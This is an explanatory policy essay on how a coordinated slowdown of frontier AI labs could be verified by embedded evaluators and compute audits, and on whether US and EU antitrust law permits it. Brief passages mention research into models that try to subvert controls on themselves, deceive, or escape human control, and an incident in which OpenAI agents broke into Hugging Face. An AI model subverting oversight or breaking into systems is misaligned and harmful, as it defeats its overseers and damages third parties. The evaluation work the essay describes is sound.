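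Anthropic's fear of helping other developers go faster is a good reason for some redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But outsiders can't tell whether every redaction was made for that reason. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full version and say whether it supports the published conclusions.

METR has also been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". But METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, so we can't tell from this case what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use.

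### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations, each with a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

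The terms differ most in what the evaluators can see and publish:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
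| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. That would be a serious flaw in checking an agreement to slow down, because a company can break one without releasing anything. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them but is still part of OpenAI.

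Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

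OpenAI's four assessors study how its models behave and how well it monitors them. None is assigned to count OpenAI's training runs or check how soon its researchers start using a new model, so the current program couldn't verify a slowdown.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. A bank can't remove them or withhold its records, and the regulators can fine it or order it to stop a practice. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic let it in voluntarily.

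In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but the rest of the criticism still applies.

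Money can also compromise an evaluator. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but regulators set the fees, so a bank can't stop paying after a harsh report.

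Unlike bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential, METR can publish what it finds. Legal powers also don't guarantee effective oversight. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

An evaluator checking an agreement between rivals might not need to punish anyone. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down, OpenAI could respond by speeding up again, and that threat would give Anthropic a reason to keep its promise. For the threat to work, METR must be free to report quickly, and Anthropic must not be able to end METR's access as soon as it decides to cheat. A contract could require Anthropic to give several months' notice before ending access, and to tell the other companies as soon as it gives notice.

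Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could prove false. Promises about pace are easier to check, because whether a company began a training run before January is a matter of fact, while experts could argue for months about whether a model is safe. This is a reason to prefer agreements based on dates or computing power to agreements that take effect when a model becomes dangerous.

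### Monitoring computing power

An auditor can calculate the computing power used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, do about 2 × 10^26 operations. An auditor inside the company can check each number against the logs.

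Outsiders can use satellite images and a data center's electricity supply to estimate how many chips it holds. They have much more difficulty telling what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

Small errors also matter. A company with a million chips could do the training run above in 120 days using only 5% of them. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting capabilities research to about 5% of a company's computing power, so a company that hid another 5% from the auditor would double the computing power it uses for that research. Because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year.

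### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may notice cheating that an auditor would miss, such as a banned project run under a new name. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of that law. Breaking a private promise to slow down might be neither, so an agreement would need its own protection for employees who report violations.

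Staff also need someone safe to talk to. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it can tell the public that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from rumors, but they would discourage an employee who wanted to report the company in secret.

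Even a well-protected employee may see too little to know whether the company is cheating. Researchers told to make training more efficient, for example, may not know whether the company has already used up its agreed share of computing power. Whistleblowers are most useful for telling an auditor where to look.

### How soon would an outsider catch up?

Suppose a coalition of developers leads an outsider by *L* months at the normal rate of progress, and then slows to 1/*k* of that rate. After *t* months the coalition has made *t*/*k* months' worth of progress, while the outsider has made *t*. The outsider catches up when

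*t* = *L* + *t*/*k*, which gives *t* = *Lk*/(*k* − 1).

If an outsider keeps moving at full speed, the time a coalition gains for safety work before it is caught equals its original lead, however much the coalition slows down. A coalition with a six-month lead that halves its speed will be caught in 12 months. It will have made progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so it gains six months. If it stops completely, the outsider will catch up in six months, and the coalition again gains six.

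The coalition can gain more if the outsider is slower. If the outsider moves at a fraction *r* of the normal rate, it catches up after *L*/(*r* − 1/*k*) months, or never if *r* is no greater than 1/*k*. The table gives the number of months until it catches up:

| | Coalition at half speed | Coalition at quarter speed | Coalition stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month lead, outsider at full speed | 6 | 4 | 3 |
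| 6-month lead, outsider at full speed | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 3-month lead, outsider at three-quarters speed | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 6-month lead, outsider at three-quarters speed | 24 | 12 | 8 |

In the last row, a coalition that slows to half speed gains 12 months for safety work, while one that stops gains only eight. The slow outsider needs four months to make the progress that the coalition could make in three at full speed, so any further progress by the coalition adds to the time gained. A gentle slowdown therefore makes better use of the lead than a full stop.

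An outsider might be slower because it can't buy enough chips, or because it depends on copying the coalition's models. If half of its progress comes from copying, halving the coalition's speed would reduce the outsider's speed to about three-quarters of what it was. But an outsider whose AI began to speed up its own research would catch up sooner than these figures suggest.

These leads are close to current estimates. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model earlier in 2026, the company estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The real lead may be longer, because American companies have more capable models that they haven't released, but it could disappear overnight if the weights were stolen.

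Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work. With a six-month lead and the coalition at half speed, gaining one year would require holding Chinese developers to 75% of the normal rate, and gaining two would require holding them to 62.5%. With a three-month lead, even one year would require holding them to 62.5%.

American holdouts pose the same problem, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a coalition halved its speed and xAI were two months behind, xAI would catch up in four months. Congress could force xAI to slow down, but it has no such power over DeepSeek.

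DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models. If a coalition held back a model that could help make a biological weapon, its delay would protect the public only until someone published a model with the same ability. A slowdown should also restrict the weights that the coalition's own members publish, since outsiders could build on them.

### Does slowing down require a deal with China?

Amodei thinks democratic countries can slow down together without waiting for China if they also keep China from getting advanced chips. He says the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and in his second essay he supports three bills on export controls, as Mowshowitz recounts. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. In the calculation above, export controls work by lowering *r*. Amodei also wants talks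 with China, but this aim may conflict with the controls, because Chinese officials could easily see a slowdown combined with export controls as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

The AI Futures Project holds that only an international agreement would provide enough time. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, and objects that this would take many years, while the American lead over China is much shorter. The arithmetic supports this objection, because if aligning superintelligent AI takes five years of extra work, no plausible lead is sufficient unless Chinese developers slow down almost as much as American ones.

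Lifland recommends a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and names two possible deals, Plan A and Plan S. Under Plan S, which comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs, ban some research, and enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The two governments would have to let outsiders inspect data centers that both consider vital to national security. If China refused, Lifland would want the United States to try to slow Chinese developers by other means.

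A coalition that slows down alone uses up some of its lead over China, but it can return to full speed before the lead is gone. With a six-month lead, four months at half speed would use up only two months of it. Some people reject any slowdown because they think it would hand China the lead, and their objection has more force if nobody knows how large the lead is. A coalition that believed it was six months ahead but was only three months ahead would be caught in half the time it expected, and a secret Chinese project could be more advanced than any public Chinese model. American officials would therefore need good intelligence about Chinese developers before they could plan a long slowdown.

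### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a first step during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Before the summit, economic officials had discussed warning each other early about AI threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

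A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the attack. Amodei welcomed the agreement.

The AI communication channel between the US and China doesn't limit what either country builds, and their leaders seem to disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026).

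The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Each side could check that agreement by counting the other's missile silos from space. A treaty on AI would be harder to check because satellite images can show a data center but not whether anyone is training a new model there.

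## Would antitrust law allow developers to slow down together?

Even if developers could check each other's promises to slow down, antitrust law might prohibit those promises. It stops competitors from agreeing not to compete, and a coordinated pause is an agreement between competitors to hold back their newest products. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but that it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

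### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. State attorneys general and injured customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times what they lost.

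A plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement. If Anthropic stops a training run because its own staff are worried, and OpenAI sees this and stops as well, the two companies haven't made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that competitors don't break Section 1 of the Sherman Act just by acting alike, even if each expects the others to do the same. The plaintiff needs facts suggesting that they agreed.

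Those facts don't have to include a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it. But each knew that the others had received the letter, and a distributor that agreed alone would have risked losing business. The Court held that accepting the invitation in those circumstances was enough to form a conspiracy.

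The plaintiff must also show that the agreement was unreasonable. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants then try to show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. Defendants win most of these cases, though a case can last for years.

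Some agreements are per se illegal, which means that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the classic example. Another is an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. If oil companies agreed to pump less oil, they would raise the price, just as price-fixing would. A coordinated pause by AI developers has the form of an output restriction.

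### Is safety a defense?

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that output restrictions are "ordinarily condemned" as per se illegal because they are so likely to harm competition. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games each college could show on television. The Court made an exception for the NCAA because rival teams must agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, before they have anything to sell. It applied the rule of reason instead, but still found the limits illegal.

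AI developers would struggle to use the same exception. Each can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. If they argued that a disaster would destroy the market for everyone, they would be arguing that competition is dangerous, and the Court had already rejected a similar argument.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to consider whether competition made buildings less safe, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

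The engineers' rule covered every project, whether dangerous or not, and it protected the engineers' fees. A pause after a failed safety test could be temporary and limited to models with a specific dangerous capability, and many of the people it protected would not be customers. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause with a clear trigger.

This sympathy would be hard to fit into the rule of reason, under which a court weighs benefits to competition. Preventing a pandemic is an enormous benefit, but not to competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects to weighing safety against lost competition at all, arguing that agencies aren't qualified to do it and that once they accepted one goal other than competition, they would have to consider many others.

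Developers would do better to present safety as part of the quality of their product. An agreed test could benefit competition by helping buyers choose between models and letting companies compete to score well. But this argument supports a common test much better than it supports a pause, because a pause gives buyers less to choose from.

### From publishing research to a pausing contract

Developers' legal risk depends on what they do together. The ratings below are rough estimates based on case law, because courts have not yet ruled on these arrangements in AI.

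| Conduct | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Does it limit output? | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | No | No | Very low |
| Sharing incidents and jailbreaks | Yes | No | Low, if companies leave out prices and release plans |
| Testing each other's models | Yes | Not directly | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Common safety standards | Yes | Yes, if members can't sell models that fail | Moderate |
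| Parallel pauses, each company deciding alone | No | Yes | Low, unless a court infers an agreement |
| Pauses triggered by a shared auditor | Probably, through the auditor | Yes | High |
| A pausing contract | Yes | Yes | Very high |

Sharing a jailbreak does not stop any company from selling its products, but the danger is that a conversation about safety turns into one about business. For example, an engineer who warns a rival that next month's model can write malware also reveals that a new model is coming next month. The rival might then delay its own release or keep its prices up.

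Joint testing raises the same problem, especially before release. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models already on sale, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would draw regulators' attention. An outside evaluator can reduce the risk by testing both companies' unreleased models and telling each company only what it needs to fix in its own.

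Common standards are legal in many industries, but companies have abused them. Steel companies once packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its safety code, arguing that the plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. A standards body for AI would be easier to defend in court if its tests were based on published evidence, outsiders could vote, and any developer could submit a model. A body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would attract suspicion if its tests excluded open models.

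#### Parallel pauses

The delays at OpenAI in September and at Anthropic in November were lawful if each company decided alone, but a court could infer an agreement from facts such as private talks between the companies shortly beforehand. Courts are also suspicious when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same.

This creates a problem for companies that say they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would do little except change who leads. If several developers later slowed down in the same month, a plaintiff could quote such arguments as evidence that none of them would have done so without an agreement. Anthropic's decision to slow down in November, without waiting for anyone to follow, is some evidence that a developer would slow down on its own.

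A company can face antitrust charges for a proposal that nobody accepts. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors what it would do to end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude under a law that does not require an agreement, and Valassis settled. Only the FTC can enforce that law, so customers cannot sue under it. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did has a similar form, though it concerned safety and not prices.

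#### Shared auditors and contracts

Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend than a contract between developers. Each developer would sign only with the auditor. However, one company's failed test would still reduce what another company sells.

Courts can treat separate contracts as a single conspiracy. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us made deals with toy makers, each of which agreed to restrict what it sold to cheaper warehouse stores. The FTC found that the toy makers had agreed only on condition that their competitors did too, and a federal appeals court upheld its finding of a conspiracy among them in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). The auditor's contracts would be linked in much the same way, because no developer would sign unless the others did.

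The link would be weaker if a failed test bound only the company whose model had failed. Each developer could promise the auditor to pause its own dangerous models, whatever anyone else did. Such a contract would probably carry much less antitrust risk, but it would not solve the problem that made developers want a joint pause, because their competitors could keep going.

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to assist it instead. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead therefore thinks that keeping the promise might create an unlawful agreement to limit output.

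### Why a credible pause is easy to prove in court

In the stag hunt described earlier, company B can reassure company A with a written commitment, a duty to report failed tests, access for an evaluator, and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Suppose developers A and B sign a contract to stop training any model that fails a biology test. When A's model fails in March, A notifies B, and both stop that week. An evaluator inspects their logs and confirms that neither has restarted. In April, B restarts early and pays A $500 million under the contract. A plaintiff could obtain the contract, the notice, the evaluator's report and the payment record, which together would be as strong as the evidence in almost any conspiracy case.

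The companies could try to reduce their legal risk by relying on an unwritten understanding that each will go slowly for a while. This would be nearly useless for safety because neither company could tell what counts as cheating. It might also still be illegal, since the Supreme Court found an illegal conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit* even though the distributors had no contract with each other.

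Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from making the arrangements most likely to work. Agreeing on a penalty for racing could get them out of a prisoner's dilemma, but the agreement could also expose them to treble damages.

### Competition law in Europe

Developers that sell in the European Union also have to follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking it. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how EU competition law applies to proposals for cooperation between AI developers and how to reconcile the two.

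Article 101 is stricter than Section 1 about companies sharing plans with rivals. European courts presume that a company will take a rival's plans into account once it learns them. If Google privately told OpenAI when it would release its next model, both could be breaking the law even if neither had promised anything.

However, Article 101 contains an exception that might cover a pause. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves the companies facing real competition. In principle, even an agreement to restrict output can qualify.

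In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to society from less pollution as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. This reasoning is closer to what AI developers need than anything in the American cases above.

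The analogy is limited because AI developers would be holding back their best products, not withdrawing their worst as the washing-machine makers did. The Commission could estimate how much electricity a more efficient machine saves, but nobody can yet calculate how many deaths a six-month pause would prevent. Developers would therefore have trouble showing that the benefit outweighs the harm or that a shorter pause wouldn't have been enough.

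European regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI developers that adopted a common safety standard could similarly break competition law if they agreed, openly or tacitly, that none would go beyond it.

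### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want treble damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

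The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer. On the day it appeared, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly said they agreed with its proposals, and the plaintiffs treat these replies as acceptance. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They cite only executives' public statements and press reports, not internal documents or confidential witnesses.

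On September 14, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written in the essay that some safety conversations would need a waiver. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

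The plaintiffs say that slower progress harmed subscribers by making their paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

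#### Weak points

The main weakness is that the replies don't obviously amount to an agreement. A chief executive can endorse an essay without promising to do what it recommends, and Amodei's essay does not specify how much each company should slow down or when it should start. In the first step of his plan, each developer brings in evaluators on its own. A judge who follows *Twombly* could find that the companies had only announced similar opinions.

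The plaintiffs could answer with *Interstate Circuit*. In that case, as in the developers' case, everyone in the industry knew about the invitation, and the plan made more sense for each company if the others joined. But each film distributor in *Interstate Circuit* had gone on to impose the restrictions the letter asked for. In September 2026, the plaintiffs needed to show that the developers had done more than talk.

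Lehane's remark is the plaintiffs' strongest evidence because it concerns work already under way. However, OpenAI said the work was on a standards body, and designing common tests is much easier to defend than limiting the speed of research. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages and find out whether the companies also discussed the pace of research.

The companies also have a constitutional defense. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors can jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. This should protect the parts of Amodei's essay that call for government action, but it would not protect a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

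The plaintiffs will also find it hard to measure their losses. As an invented example, if 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month slowdown makes their subscriptions 5% less valuable, they would lose $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million after trebling. The 5% is the hardest of these numbers to establish. The alleged agreement was six days old when the plaintiffs sued, so subscribers could hardly have noticed slower progress. The plaintiffs could still seek a court order, since that requires only a threat of harm.

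The plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays are the first results of the agreement, though the companies would reply that each acted alone. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The first important test will probably be a motion to dismiss. The judge would assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they plausibly describe an illegal agreement.

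The risk of an antitrust case can deter companies from coordinating even if they would probably win. As Felstead notes, a developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who aren't bound by a federal decision not to sue.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. To enable them, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part. Such a waiver would let the companies discuss a slowdown without fear that a court would treat the discussion as evidence of a conspiracy, but it might not let them agree to slow down.

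Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no reason to wait for it. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption to admit evaluators or publish its safety tests, and it can probably help write common standards under existing law. A binding limit on how fast several companies improve their models, however, may require an exemption.

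The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded three days after the essay appeared. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors, while the exemption would let existing companies work together. He called this a personal opinion and said that Trump would set federal policy on AI.

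Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The administration then called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the request, which the companies had made to Congress and federal regulators, as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would be much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

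Congress had been more open to the idea. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. Critics outside the administration were as skeptical as Ferguson. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

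The antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption too. The Chamber asked whether existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from harmful agreements, or whether companies need an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was that Congress should leave the law alone but agency guidance would help. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without one. The Chamber did not name the experts it quoted, so readers can't tell whether any of them advise AI companies.

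An official's approval alone would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and supported their scheme to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant it. Trump's signature on the White House accord would therefore not protect developers that went beyond its terms and agreed to slow down.

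Congress has authorized waivers for some purposes, however. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to organize voluntary agreements between companies when national defense requires them. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense in antitrust cases. The government used this law in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration that wanted a slowdown could try to use it for AI, but the current one has shown no interest.

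### What could make a joint slowdown lawful?

The remedies differ in who has to act and whether they would protect an actual pause:

| Remedy | Who must act | What companies would gain | Would it protect a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC | A clearer idea of when the agencies will sue | Not from private or state lawsuits |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, when companies ask | An answer about one specific plan | Not from private or state lawsuits |
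| Amended research law | Congress | The rule of reason and lower damages | Partly |
| Exemption for sharing information | Congress | Freedom to exchange warnings | No |
| Statutory duty to pause | Congress | No need for an agreement | Yes |

The agencies could act fastest by issuing guidelines. They published guidelines on collaborations between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, calling them out of date. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

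Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a pause. Their main "safety zone" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, so it would not have covered the leading developers acting together, and it excluded agreements that are per se illegal. Felstead wants new guidelines that address AI safety research directly. New guidelines could also describe when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, though courts don't have to follow the agencies' guidelines.

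Companies could describe their specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department told an electric power research group that it would not challenge a plan to share information about cyberattacks. Reviews often take months, and one of the Chamber's experts wanted "prompt (!)" replies. During the pandemic, the agencies promised to answer some requests within a week, so faster reviews are possible when officials consider the matter urgent.

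Companies could first seek such a letter for a modest plan, such as joint tests of unreleased models. If the reply were favorable, other developers could copy the plan. If the department refused, the companies would find out before breaking the law, but they would already have made their plan public.

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of research collaborations through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. If the venture has notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of treble damages. Joint safety testing and research could qualify, but the law expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

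Felstead suggests changing the exclusion to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with a narrow trigger such as a newly found dangerous capability. The process would be public, time-limited and open to review. This would stop a court from condemning a pause automatically, and in the invented example above it would reduce what the companies owe from $180 million to $60 million. The companies would still have to win under the rule of reason, and they could lose because of *Professional Engineers* unless Congress also told judges to count safety as a benefit.

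A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organizations that develop standards. To qualify, an organization must be open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would therefore have a reason to admit its critics, and the three companies would still need to be careful about what they said in its meetings.

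The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is another possible model. Under it, companies could exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without violating antitrust law. The act might already cover some warnings about AI models, but Felstead would prefer a clear exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. Companies could then share jailbreaks and test results with more confidence, though the exemption would not allow them to agree to stop training. Companies can't always depend on such protection. Congress gave the 2015 law an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

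Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer to stop when a model passed a specified threshold, because the companies would then have no need to agree with each other. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that developers' own incentives don't lead them to manage these risks. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called on Congress to help regulate AI (in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

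A state might be able to impose such a duty too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the Sherman Act does not apply to restrictions that a state itself imposes. To exempt a private deal between AI companies, California would have to adopt the policy as its own and actively supervise how the companies carried it out, rather than just approve the deal.

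Lawmakers would also have to settle questions that developers have left open, including which capability should trigger a pause and who decides when it ends. They could let a regulator set the technical details and revise them as tests improve. The antitrust problem would largely disappear, but officials would need enough evidence to justify stopping work that companies wanted to continue.

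## Can the industry be trusted to set its own limits?

Companies that agree to limit themselves usually do it for their own gain. Congress could exempt AI developers from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on safety, but that wouldn't improve their motives.

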